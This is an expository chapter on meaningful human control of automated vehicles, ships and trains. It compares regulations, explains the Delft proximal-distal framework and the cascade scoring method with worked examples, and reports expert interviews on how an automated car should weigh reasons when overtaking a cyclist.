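The approach differs from that of the older regulations. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task safely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global text requires evidence from simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, followed by monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.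 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the shared validation method as a way to avoid fragmented national approaches.

Some of these vehicles have a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to drive when the vehicle signals. Others have none, as the automotive security firm AUTOCRYPT notes in *The UN GTR for ADS*. One fixed takeover time would hardly suit both a motorway car and a shuttle without a steering wheel, and each manufacturer can argue for its own in the safety case.

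The drawback is that different officials may judge the same argument differently. A safety case is a good place for an operational definition, but the manufacturer has to supply it. A company could include the 59-driver test from the worked example, or cite published studies of takeover times and test nobody. The authority then has to decide whether the evidence is enough. The motoring federation FIA was right to describe the new texts cautiously, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, as the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

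### National law and the person in charge

The UN regulations are about vehicles, so countries have had to decide what to call the person who is no longer driving. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. They still have a driver's other duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

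The "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. It must show that it is of good repute and has the money and ability to meet its obligations. If the vehicle can travel with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information or give safety information that is false.

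The Act makes clear when the user's immunity ends, which insurers and manufacturers had asked about. The immunity continues during a takeover request and ends when the transition period runs out, so a crash 6 seconds into a 10-second period is not the user's offence. But the Act doesn't specify how long the period should be, and the length is set in each vehicle's authorisation. The Act also contains no test for its general standard, that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers have to elaborate that standard in a statement of safety principles.

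Much of the Act depends on secondary legislation, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* helps clear up the confusion over level 3 by explaining that a car approved under Regulation 157 performs the driving task "instead of the driver" while the system is on.

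Germany instead relies on a person outside the vehicle. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be a natural person, so a company can't fill the role with software or a department. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses the situation and decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the vehicle, and must contact the passengers without delay if the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition. The supervisor doesn't have to monitor the vehicle continuously, because the vehicle must be able to reach that condition unaided.

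A 2022 implementing ordinance also requires the supervisor to have qualifications, including a technical degree or equivalent vocational qualification in a relevant field. German law comes closer to tracing than the British Act does, since it requires an identifiable person with some technical understanding of the vehicle. But the qualification does not show that the supervisor knows the weaknesses of a particular model, and "without delay" is not a testable threshold. If a supervisor with 20 vehicles takes four minutes to respond to one of them, the statute alone is not enough to determine whether that was too long.

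American federal law regulates vehicle equipment through safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. Several of the standards are written for a driver who presses a brake pedal or reads the gear display. A manufacturer that wants to leave out the pedal or display can apply to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to revise the standards on gear selection, windscreen clearing and lamps so that vehicles with no manual controls could comply without an exemption.

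These decisions determine which controls a vehicle may lack, but not who must be able to intervene once the controls are gone. The states and the companies largely decide that. Removing the wheel and pedals also keeps an occupant out of Elish's moral crumple zone, because nobody can claim that the occupant should have braked.

### Ships: one master at a time

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships with functions that are controlled remotely or performed autonomously by software, with or without a crew. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the size threshold as 500 gross tonnage, and the adopting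 resolution invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

The code has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory, and nearly every provision uses "should". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to its announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). Several delegations thought that unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Until a mandatory version takes effect, the binding rules are conventions written for ships with crews, including the collision regulations, which autonomous ships must also follow.

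It is more definite about responsibility than any of the road rules. Every ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however it is operated. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking responsibility. Software may draw up a voyage plan, but may not use it until the master has checked and approved it.

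This arrangement does well on the part of tracing that concerns accepting responsibility, because the master can hardly believe that somebody else is in charge. It is less certain to do well on the part that concerns understanding. The code requires remote operators to have qualifications at least equal to the international standard for seafarers, plus extra training in remote operation. But the Committee has left detailed guidance on that training to an "experience-building phase" over the next few years. According to IMO, it also postponed a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction to the same phase. The code therefore gives the least guidance on the subject that the crews of *Sjøborg* and *Viking Sky* most needed help with.

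A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators must be able to see whether the connection to the ship is working, which systems they can control and where the ship is currently being controlled from. Only one place may control a ship at a time. If a centre has approval for one ship and the company adds a second, the administration may have to review the approval. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator.

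The provisions on intervention resemble the Delft account fairly closely. Operators must be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, check its decisions where appropriate and override it. The override must be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and "allow for control to be taken immediately". People must also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they assume control. These requirements are compatible if the ship warns the operator early enough and the override works immediately when used.

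Only the first is easy to test, because an inspector can press the switch and see what happens. The code sets no figure for "ample time". A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 463 metres a minute, so a two-minute warning comes when the ship is less than a kilometre from the danger, and a ten-minute warning when it is 4.6 kilometres away. Two minutes might be enough for an operator who is already watching that ship, but might not be for one who is busy with another. The code gives an administration no common basis for rejecting either figure.

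It does give administrations a procedure for setting one. The owner has to write a "concept of operations" describing who does what, in which conditions and from where, and assess its risks. Trials and surveys then check the result, and remote operators have to take part in validation in realistic scenarios. A careful administration could require, for instance, that operators correctly describe the traffic around the ship within three minutes of an alert, and then test whether they can, but another could accept a written assurance that operators will have enough time.

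### Trains: protecting the track instead

Railway engineers describe automation with "grades of automation", which the international standard IEC 62290-1 defines for urban railways. Below grade 2, a driver runs the train by hand, either on sight or under the supervision of a train protection system. At grade 2 the train starts, runs and stops automatically between stations, but a driver in the front cab watches the track and can stop the train for an obstacle. At grade 3 an attendant is on board but doesn't have to watch the track, and at grade 4 the train can run with no staff on board.

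The railway grades look similar to SAE's levels, which describe who drives, but they also cover who closes the doors, who notices a person on the line and who deals with a fire. Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 therefore requires something else to take over the driver's lookout.

IEC 62267, the safety standard for driverless and unattended urban trains, applies only to lines that run on their own protected guideway. It lists hazards, such as a passenger falling from the platform or getting caught in a door, and possible safeguards for each. Operators can close off the platform edge with doors, as the Lille metro did when it opened in 1983, or detect people on the track and stop the train, as the driverless lines in Nuremberg do. The standard leaves the responsible authorities to decide how safe a line must be and which safeguards will achieve that.

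Staff in the control centre of such a line still speak to passengers, respond to alarms and organise evacuations. But the designers and authorities exercise distal control by keeping people off the track, so under the standard the safety of each train does not depend on someone noticing an obstacle within a few seconds. This is the same solution as giving the shuttle a separate lane, on a larger scale.

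Keeping people and vehicles off the line is probably the most reliable form of control in any of these rules, and also the hardest to apply elsewhere. A city can't fence off its streets, and fencing a whole national rail network with its level crossings would cost a great deal. A main-line train without a driver therefore needs either an obstacle detector that works at the train's stopping distance or a line from which people and vehicles are effectively excluded. A road specification can still use the principle where access can be restricted, for example by limiting a driverless truck to a private road in a port.

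### Why the EU AI Act mostly does not apply directly

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the best-known legal text on human oversight of AI. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and decide not to use the system or to disregard its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe stop with a button or something similar. The article also includes a warning about "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. It sets no time limits or pass mark for these abilities.

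Under Article 2(2), only a few articles of the Act, not including Article 14, apply to an AI system that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by a law in Annex I, Section B. Section B lists the laws on the approval of motor vehicles and tractors, on marine equipment and on the interoperability of railways. For aviation, it covers security equipment and unmanned aircraft. Crewed airliners are not among the listed products, so AI in them does not become high-risk by this route.

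Article 14 can still affect transport indirectly. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sectoral laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes new technical rules. A future European rule on vehicle approval could therefore contain a version of Article 14 that specifies times and tests, which the original does not. Until the Commission writes such a rule, a carmaker cannot be refused approval for breaching Article 14.

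Article 14 applies directly in some exceptional cases. Annex III of the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, such as software that controls traffic signals. The 2024 text also listed recreational craft and cableways in Section A of Annex I, and products in that section face the full set of duties. An AI safety system on a yacht could therefore fall under Article 14 even if a similar system on a cargo ship did not.

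The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the 2026 amendments left the transport laws in Section B. It added a way for manufacturers of Section B products to test AI systems in real conditions, but this concerns trials, not oversight. A compliance file should cite the consolidated text of the Act, because a proposal has less authority than the law that follows it.

### Where the numbers are

The table shows the rules as of early October 2026. "Empty" means that the rule specifies nothing for that cell, though an authority or manufacturer may fill it for a particular vehicle. Only the two older UN regulations give numbers for a person's control, and none of the rules sets a pass rate for a sample of the people who will use the machine.

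| Rule | Person named | What that person must be able to do | Number given | Test prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Driver | Stay available; take over on request | At least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop | Tests of the car's monitoring, signals and stopping; empty for drivers' performance |
| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance, original text) | Driver | Supervise throughout; override at any time | First warning after 5 seconds; at most 50 newtons to override the steering | Audit, track and road tests; empty for mental attention |
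| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving systems; not yet in force) | Fallback user, if the vehicle has one | Resume driving when asked | Left largely to the manufacturer's safety case | Audit, track and road tests, with simulation |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | User-in-charge; authorised self-driving entity | User: take control by the end of the transition period. Entity: answer for how the vehicle drives | Empty; each authorisation sets the period | Empty in the Act |
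| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres; deactivate the vehicle; contact passengers | Empty ("without delay") | Qualifications required; empty for response time |
| US federal vehicle safety standards | Empty; the manufacturer certifies the vehicle | Empty for vehicles without manual controls | Empty | Equipment tests; empty for human control |
| IMO MASS Code (not mandatory) | Master; remote operators | Understand, supervise and override; take over when necessary | Empty ("ample time") | Surveys and realistic trials; empty for a pass mark |
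| IEC 62267 (driverless urban trains) | Control-centre and other operating staff | Respond to alarms and emergencies | Empty | Hazard analysis and checks of the safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not directly applicable to most transport) | People assigned to oversee the system | Understand, disregard and stop the system | Empty | Empty in the article |

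## Listing the people who control the vehicle and scoring their control

The rules name only one or two people for each machine, such as a driver, a supervisor or a master, but many others affect what it does. A level 2 system for motorways depends on the driver, the engineers who wrote the lane-keeping software, the manager who decided where drivers may use it, the road authority that repaints the lines, the official who approved the car and the legislators who set the speed limit. A designer who wants the car's behaviour to be traceable to a person must first list all of them. The list for a driverless taxi omits the driver and adds passengers, remote assistants, dispatchers and the technicians who clean the sensors.

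### From the steering wheel to the speed limit

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. At the strategic level, a driver decides whether, when and by which route to travel. At the tactical level, the driver decides, usually within seconds, on manoeuvres such as overtaking a truck or waiting for a larger gap. At the operational level, the driver makes the small corrections to steering and speed that carry out the manoeuvre, often without thinking about them.

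The strategic, tactical and operational levels show which decisions a system takes over from the driver. SAE's dynamic driving task covers the tactical and operational levels but not the strategic one, so even an SAE level 5 car gets its destination from a person. A basic SAE level 2 system takes over operational corrections and leaves overtaking to the driver. If the car is allowed to start overtaking without the driver's confirmation, as the recent UNECE proposals would permit, a tactical decision moves to the software, and its programmers become more important on the list.

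Michon's model describes only the driver. In 2020 the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio extended it to other people, drawing on work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman on how small intentions fit into larger plans. They placed reasons, and the people who hold them, on a scale from proximal (simple, and close in time and space to what the vehicle does) to distal (more general and further away).

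When the motorway car brakes behind a slow truck, for example, the most proximal reason is the driver's intention to keep a safe gap. The driver's plan to be home by six comes next, then the manufacturer's choice of following distance, made years earlier, and finally the legislators' wish to reduce road deaths. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) uses a similar series for partly automated cars, in which steering is an operational reason, overtaking a tactical one, going home a strategic one and respecting regulations a moral one.

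A person's place on the scale depends on the behaviour in question. A taxi company's dispatcher is distant from a car's late braking but may be the closest person to the decision that put the car on an icy road. A distant person can still be important, as a regulator who never sees the car can ban it from the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale puts people in order but doesn't determine whose reasons should prevail when they conflict.

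### Human decisions inside vehicles and roads

Many of the people on the list act through objects. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) therefore adds two layers to the scale, one for the vehicle and one for the infrastructure. These layers contain objects that people have designed to reflect their reasons, such as a speed limiter or a traffic signal. Only the human layer contains people who can be responsible. The table simplifies the paper's diagram.

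| Layer | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Policymakers, regulators, designers | Driver |
| Vehicle | Operational design domain; vehicle law; messages from other vehicles and traffic centres | Goals and limits in the control software; driver assistance functions |
| Infrastructure | Road design; physical condition of the road; traffic management centres | Traffic signals, road markings and signs |

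Calvert and colleagues concede that people could argue about where some of these items belong. A faded lane marking, for instance, is part of the road's physical condition, which they treat as distal, but it is also a road marking, which they treat as proximal. They don't think the exact position matters much, and it doesn't for making a list, because a designer who considers the marking in either position can identify the person who decides when to repaint it. A list of drivers and engineers would have missed that person.

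How much control each layer has depends on the machine. On a driverless metro such as Copenhagen's, whoever designed the platforms and barriers has more influence over passengers' safety than anyone on the train.

### Learning on the road and updating from outside

Calvert and colleagues distinguish two ways control can improve after the vehicle leaves the factory. In *implicit proximal updating*, the driver or the software learns during operation. For example, a driver who nearly hits a braking car may leave a larger gap next time. In *explicit distal updating*, someone outside the vehicle deliberately changes it or the driver, for example by sending new software or requiring a training course.

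Their definition covers only changes for the better, but drivers can also learn the wrong thing. After a hundred hours without an error, a driver may conclude that there is no need to watch the road. Software that learns on the road may, after a year, no longer behave like the software that the authority approved. Deliberate updates are easier to control because somebody has to decide to release them, and that person belongs on the list.

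The chapter applies the distinction to three cases, the clearest of which involves video games. At the end of 2020, Tesla changed its software so that people could play games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the automation was steering and the driver was supposed to be supervising. In late 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla had locked the games in moving cars. The same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet pages while being driven. It reported itself to the agency and recalled the cars.

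Both companies eventually made much the same explicit distal update. Mercedes-Benz's designers made it in response to their own findings, whereas Tesla made it after press reports and pressure from the regulator. So if a list includes the regulator but nobody inside the company whose job is to look for such problems, the problems may still be corrected, but slowly.

Shaw and colleagues found in 2020 that drivers given only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as specially trained drivers to give the road their full attention when required. Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and a mock exam for people who buy an automated car. They also describe a General Motors patent application for a system that would coach drivers on the road and adapt the automation to their abilities. Such a system would combine the two kinds of updating, because engineers would design the coaching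 deliberately and the driver would learn through use.

Their last case is software that learns to do some or all of the driving. Engineers give it a goal to optimise, such as detecting objects with a certain accuracy, but it can meet that goal and still misidentify a crossing truck. Calvert and colleagues want designers to build human reasons into the goal and add a buffer for any mismatch, such as extra time to hand over control or a request for the driver's confirmation. Whoever writes the goal has a great deal of distal control, and may well be a machine-learning engineer who has never thought of the job as controlling a car.

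### Making the list and checking each name

Calvert later extended the approach to technologies other than vehicles. His framework divides a system into components and matches them with the people, organisations and processes at different distances from the technology. Designers can use it to identify who has control more reliably than by asking who seems to be in charge.

An engineer selected the camera behind the motorway car's windscreen, a supplier wrote its detection software, and a manager set the minimum light level at which the system may rely on it. If the windscreen cracks, a repair-shop technician replaces it and may have to recalibrate the camera. The technician is probably not on the manufacturer's organisation chart, but a calibration error of about a degree could make the car misjudge where its lane is.

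The team can then ask the same questions about each person. What can this person change, and how soon would the change affect the car? What do they know about the car's weaknesses? Do they know that they may have to answer for the result? Who tells them when something goes wrong? The technician can change the camera's aim immediately but may not know which functions depend on it. The manufacturer could supply clear instructions, or design the car so that the system can't be switched on until the calibration has succeeded.

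Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. They make a useful checklist once the list of people is complete:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, meaning a description of the morally significant situations in which it is supposed to work.
2. The people and the machine have appropriate and compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. If the car's software treats the driver as supervising, the driver must not believe that the car is driving itself.
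3. Each person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property is the easiest to apply to a list. Next to each name, the team writes what the person must do, whether they can do it and whether anyone has authorised them to do it. An engineer may know how to correct a dangerous fault but lack the authority to release the correction without permission from three managers. A fleet director may have the authority to ground every vehicle but be unable to respond to a fault because they never see the fault reports.

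### The cascade score

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, went further and proposed a way to score tracing. They score four aspects in order on a six-point scale that runs up to 5:

- A: operational control of the vehicle
- B: the involvement of a human
- C: that human's ability to understand and use the system
- D: that human's understanding of their own moral responsibility for it

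The evaluator scores each person on the list for each aspect and takes the highest score. The idea is that one fully capable person may be enough, so nine other people who don't understand the car should not pull the score down. The evaluator then moves from A to D, and at each step keeps the lower of the new score and the score carried over from the step before. The figure left after D is the total. If A, B, C and D stand for the highest scores, the result is

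T = min(A, B, C, D).

The lowest score therefore limits the total, however high the others are. Calvert and colleagues scored a dual-mode car, which either a human or the automation can drive, at 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding of the system and 2 for understanding of moral responsibility, giving a total of 2 out of 5. An average, 3.25, would have hidden the two low scores. The designers could improve the total by raising both low scores, but raising human involvement to 5 would not change it. The order of the aspects does not affect the total, but it shows where the score first falls.

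In this example, the automation was given the 5 for operational control. Counting the automation's control is a sensible reading of the first aspect, though odd in a measure of human control. If only human steering and braking counted, every vehicle without a driver would score 0 at the first step, and no later step could raise the score. This would contradict the Delft account, which does not require anyone to be driving.

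### A driver supervising a level 2 car

This example applies the method to the motorway car, with invented scores. The driver can override the car and knows they must supervise it, but has only a vague idea of when the lane-keeping fails. The lead designer knows its limits well but considers crashes the driver's responsibility. The approval official knows the car mainly from reading the file.

| | A: operational control | B: involvement | C: understanding and use | D: moral responsibility |
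|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's software | 5 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lead designer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Approval official | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Score carried forward | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The total is 3, but it combines the designer's 4 for understanding with the driver's 3 for responsibility. Tracing requires at least one person who has both kinds of understanding. The driver, the designer and the official each have a lowest score of 2 across B, C and D, so nobody on the list deserves a 3.

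This is a serious flaw, because the method can give a perfect total to a car that fails the tracing condition completely. In the earlier school street example, the engineer understood only the car and the driver understood only their responsibility. The engineer would score 5 for the first kind of understanding and the driver 5 for the second. If the other aspects also scored 5, the total would be 5 out of 5, despite a clear responsibility gap.

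To fix this, the evaluator should find each person's lowest score and take the highest of those, instead of combining the best scores of different people. The corrected total can never exceed the original one, and it responds better to improvements. If training raises the driver's understanding from 2 to 4, the original total stays at 3 because the designer already had a 4, while the corrected total rises from 2 to 3.

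### A robotaxi with no driver

A robotaxi needs a different list of people. The passenger picks a destination and may be able to ask the car to stop. A remote assistant advises the car when it is stuck. The fleet's safety manager decides where and in what weather the cars run, receives the incident reports and can withdraw every car from service. These scores are also invented.

| | A: operational control | B: involvement | C: understanding and use | D: moral responsibility |
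|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 5 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Passenger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote assistant | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety manager | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lead designer | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Score carried forward | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The total is 4, and it stays 4 after the correction because the safety manager alone meets all three human aspects at that level. A car with nobody at the wheel can therefore score higher than one with a supervising driver.

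The result depends heavily on one person. Suppose the company appoints a manager who accepts the responsibility but barely understands the software, and so scores 1 for understanding. The original total is still 4, because the designer's 5 makes up for the manager's 1, but the corrected total falls to 3, the remote assistant's level. Even 3 is probably too high, because a remote assistant who sees a car only when it signals for help has little control over the rest of the journey.

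The cascade scores only tracing, so the robotaxi's higher score also doesn't mean that it is safer. A robotaxi whose sensors often missed cyclists could score 4 if the safety manager knew about the problem and accepted the blame, even though the car failed to track a very important human reason.

### How far to trust the scores

The evaluator sets the scores by judgement. Calvert and colleagues hoped that their framework would help vehicle manufacturers, software developers and licensing authorities. Any of the three could fill in the table, but their interests differ. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to overrate how well its own designers understand their responsibility, and an authority might do the same for its officials.

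Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different evaluators give the same vehicle the same score. They may not, because a single disputed judgement about what one person understands can change the total. Suppose three evaluators agree on every score for the corrected robotaxi example except the safety manager's understanding of moral responsibility, which they score 2, 3 and 4. Their totals are then 3, 3 and 4, and the first would have been 2 if the remote assistant had not been on the list.

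Clearer definitions of the scores would help. For the driver's understanding, a team could list five situations in which the lane-keeping fails, ask drivers to name them, and award a point for each. Several evaluators could then score the same ten vehicles independently to see how often they agree. A similar test for moral responsibility is harder to write, because people who know which answers the evaluator wants can easily give them.

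Using the lowest and highest scores is defensible because they depend only on the order of the scores. Averages would mean little, because nobody can say that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The method does assume that a 3 for involvement is comparable with a 3 for understanding, and that assumption needs justification.

No one appears to have validated the cascade by showing that vehicles with low totals have more crashes in which nobody could respond, or that investigators have more trouble finding who was responsible. The 2019 paper includes four application examples, but these show only that people can use the method. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) comes closer to the evidence needed, because it compares drivers' experience of control with measurements of their behaviour. However, it covers only the driver of a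 partly automated car and leaves out governments, regulators and manufacturers, which it acknowledges may also share control.

The cascade also lacks a pass mark. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, one of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the words "this system is fully under meaningful human control". If that is right, requiring a 5 would rule out every system, and somebody would have to justify a lower pass mark. For now, one team can reasonably use the score to compare two designs and find the weakest link, but an authority should not use it to approve or reject a vehicle.

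### Missing people and duties without means

Scoring can't correct for a person missing from the list, and the games case shows how easily someone can be left out. A team listing the people who control a Tesla's driving would name the engineers responsible for steering and braking, but might not think of whoever released the games. That release affected whether drivers watched the road, and the system depended on their doing so.

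People outside the vehicle are also easy to miss. In a truck platoon, trucks follow each other closely and exchange data, so the driver in front can affect when the trucks behind brake. That driver belongs on the list for every truck in the platoon. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, warn that many uncertainties remain about satisfactory human control of platoons.

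A list based on who steers a ship can omit people who are needed when something goes wrong, such as the crew members who fight fires. In 2017, Wróbel and colleagues reviewed 100 shipping accidents and considered what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous. They judged that groundings would have been less likely, but that the consequences of groundings and fires would probably have been worse with no crew on board to deal with them.

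The opposite mistake is to list someone who has a duty but no means to carry it out. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, found this in accidents where a driver could physically reach the controls but did not have meaningful control in the emergency. The law and the manufacturer expected the driver to act, so the list looked complete. The takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds cited in the chapter on the three layers suggest that much can depend on which driver the designer has in mind.

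Better training doesn't solve the problem if it omits the relevant system. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data triggered a new automatic control system. Calvert and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to pilots not knowing that the system was installed. This explanation fits the first crash better than the second, because Boeing told airlines about the system after the first crash. The second crew had instructions and still could not recover the aircraft, so telling people about a machine may not be enough to give them control of it.

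When a design team finds a duty of this kind, it can give the person the means to carry it out or give the duty to somebody else. If the motorway driver cannot reliably notice that the car has lost the lane, the manufacturer can make the car detect the loss and warn the driver early enough to respond. If no warning can come early enough, the car has to slow down by itself, and the duty passes to the people who design and test that function. Adding "remain alert at all times" to the driver's manual neither gives the driver the means to notice the loss nor moves the duty to somebody else.

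## Specifying the human reasons the vehicle must follow

An engineer who has a list of the people who control a vehicle still needs to know what the vehicle should do when those people want different things. Suppose an automated car taking its passenger to a meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at 13 km/h on a two-way road with a solid centre line. The law forbids crossing the line. The passenger is late, the cyclist needs room, and the driver behind wants to get past. Each kilometre behind the cyclist takes about three minutes longer than it would at 40 km/h.

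Tracking gives the engineer four reasons here but no instruction.

### From a condition to a requirement

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, which introduced the proximal-distal scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019; in print 2020) set out to make tracking usable in design. They treat tracking as a criterion that a system can meet to varying degrees. A designer first has to establish which people, and which of their reasons, matter in a situation, and then how those reasons relate to one another and to what the vehicle does. Otherwise, they warn, the choice of relevant reasons would be arbitrary.

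They think Michon's model of driving is too weak as a definition of control. By that definition, a driver controls a car if the car responds to the driver's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The passenger who typed in the destination would then have some control over the car behind the cyclist, even if she had no idea how it would behave around him. Tracking also includes the reasons of people outside the car, such as the road authority that judged overtaking dangerous there.

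The reasons a vehicle must follow are considerations that justify an action, as opposed to motives. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. The passenger's lateness explains why she wants to overtake, but whether it justifies overtaking depends on how that would affect other people. The cyclist's safety is a reason even if nobody in the car cares about it.

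Behaviour can also match a reason by accident. A car that respects the solid line stays behind the cyclist, but so does a car that can't plan an overtaking manoeuvre at all. To tell them apart, a tester can replace the solid line with a dashed one, keep the opposite lane empty and see whether the car now overtakes. If the car's choices vary between runs, the tester can measure the effect of a fact *r* as

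Δ(r) = P(overtake with r) − P(overtake without r),

where P is the share of runs in which the car overtakes, and everything except *r* stays the same. For the solid line, Δ should be strongly negative. For the colour of the cyclist's jacket, it should be about zero. A specification can set the sign and size of Δ for each fact, which turns tracking into something an engineer can test.

This measure is a simple illustration. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) developed a fuller mathematical approach, which they describe as a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control for traffic. It covers the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and takes account of behaviour, moral standards and societal values. They demonstrated it on a car overtaking a cyclist on an urban street, an example that later work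 at Delft has kept. This one demonstration shows that people can quantify control, but it does not establish that the resulting numbers are correct.

### Why counting reasons does not work

The car can stay behind the cyclist, squeeze past within its lane or cross the line. Suppose the lane is 3 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide, and the cyclist takes up the outer 0.8 metres of the lane. If the car stays in the lane, it can leave the cyclist at most 0.4 metres. To leave 1.5 metres, a common legal minimum, it has to cross the line by 1.1 metres.

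| Reason | Stay behind | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law | Followed | Followed | Ignored |
| The cyclist's safety | Followed | Ignored | Followed |
| The passenger's hurry | Ignored | Followed | Followed |
| The driver behind | Ignored | Followed | Followed |

The reasons in the first three rows come from a questionnaire that Suryana and colleagues gave to experts. Each manoeuvre follows two of these reasons and ignores the third, so counting the reasons followed produces a tie. When the driver behind is added, staying behind the cyclist still follows two reasons, but the other manoeuvres each follow three. A car that counted reasons would therefore rate squeezing past the cyclist as highly as giving him room, and would rate both above staying behind.

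Suryana's 2026 dissertation contains a more careful scoring method. It scores each possible path against each reason, combines the scores across reasons and people, applies a function that balances between people, and selects a path by its final score. The balancing function could keep the reasons of the passenger and a queue of drivers from outweighing the cyclist's, but somebody still has to decide how strong it should be.

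A fixed limit is simpler for safety. If no other reason can outweigh the cyclist's safety, the car may not squeeze past him, however many drivers are waiting. The remaining choice, between staying behind him and crossing the line, is harder because it requires weighing the law against other people's time.

### What the experts thought

To find out which reasons a car should follow, Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts on automated vehicles, mostly through their own professional networks, and interviewed 18 of them. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry. The paper reports participants from seven countries, but its participant list includes only the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel.

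The first questions were about what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. From the answers, the researchers derived 13 categories of reasons:

- safety, legal compliance, fairness and environmental responsibility
- efficiency, comfort, and acceptance by users and the public
- social legitimacy, local customs and interaction with other people
- continuous control, takeover requests and the driver's readiness

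They also sorted the reasons into normative, strategic, tactical and operational levels. Five of the 13 categories are each based on one expert's comments, so the list is more useful as a checklist for designers than as evidence of what experts agree on.

The participants then watched a video much like the example, with a double solid line, an empty opposite lane and a passenger who had an important meeting. When the researchers asked what would happen next, five experts said the human would take over and overtake the cyclist. This matters for design because, if the car ignores its passenger's hurry, a late and annoyed passenger may decide whether to overtake.

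Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. The paper names six who thought it should overtake, for reasons such as keeping traffic moving and sparing the cyclist the stress of a car close behind. One, the only participant with a background in the law on automated vehicles, thought it should stay behind. Experts raised safety on both sides, with one considering it risky to overtake and another considering it risky to hold up traffic.

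Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews. The car must always put safety first. If strictly obeying the law would obstruct aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do the practical thing, provided it fully maintains safety. The car should obey the law by default, but it may depart from a rule within careful limits when the rule conflicts with a higher-priority value.

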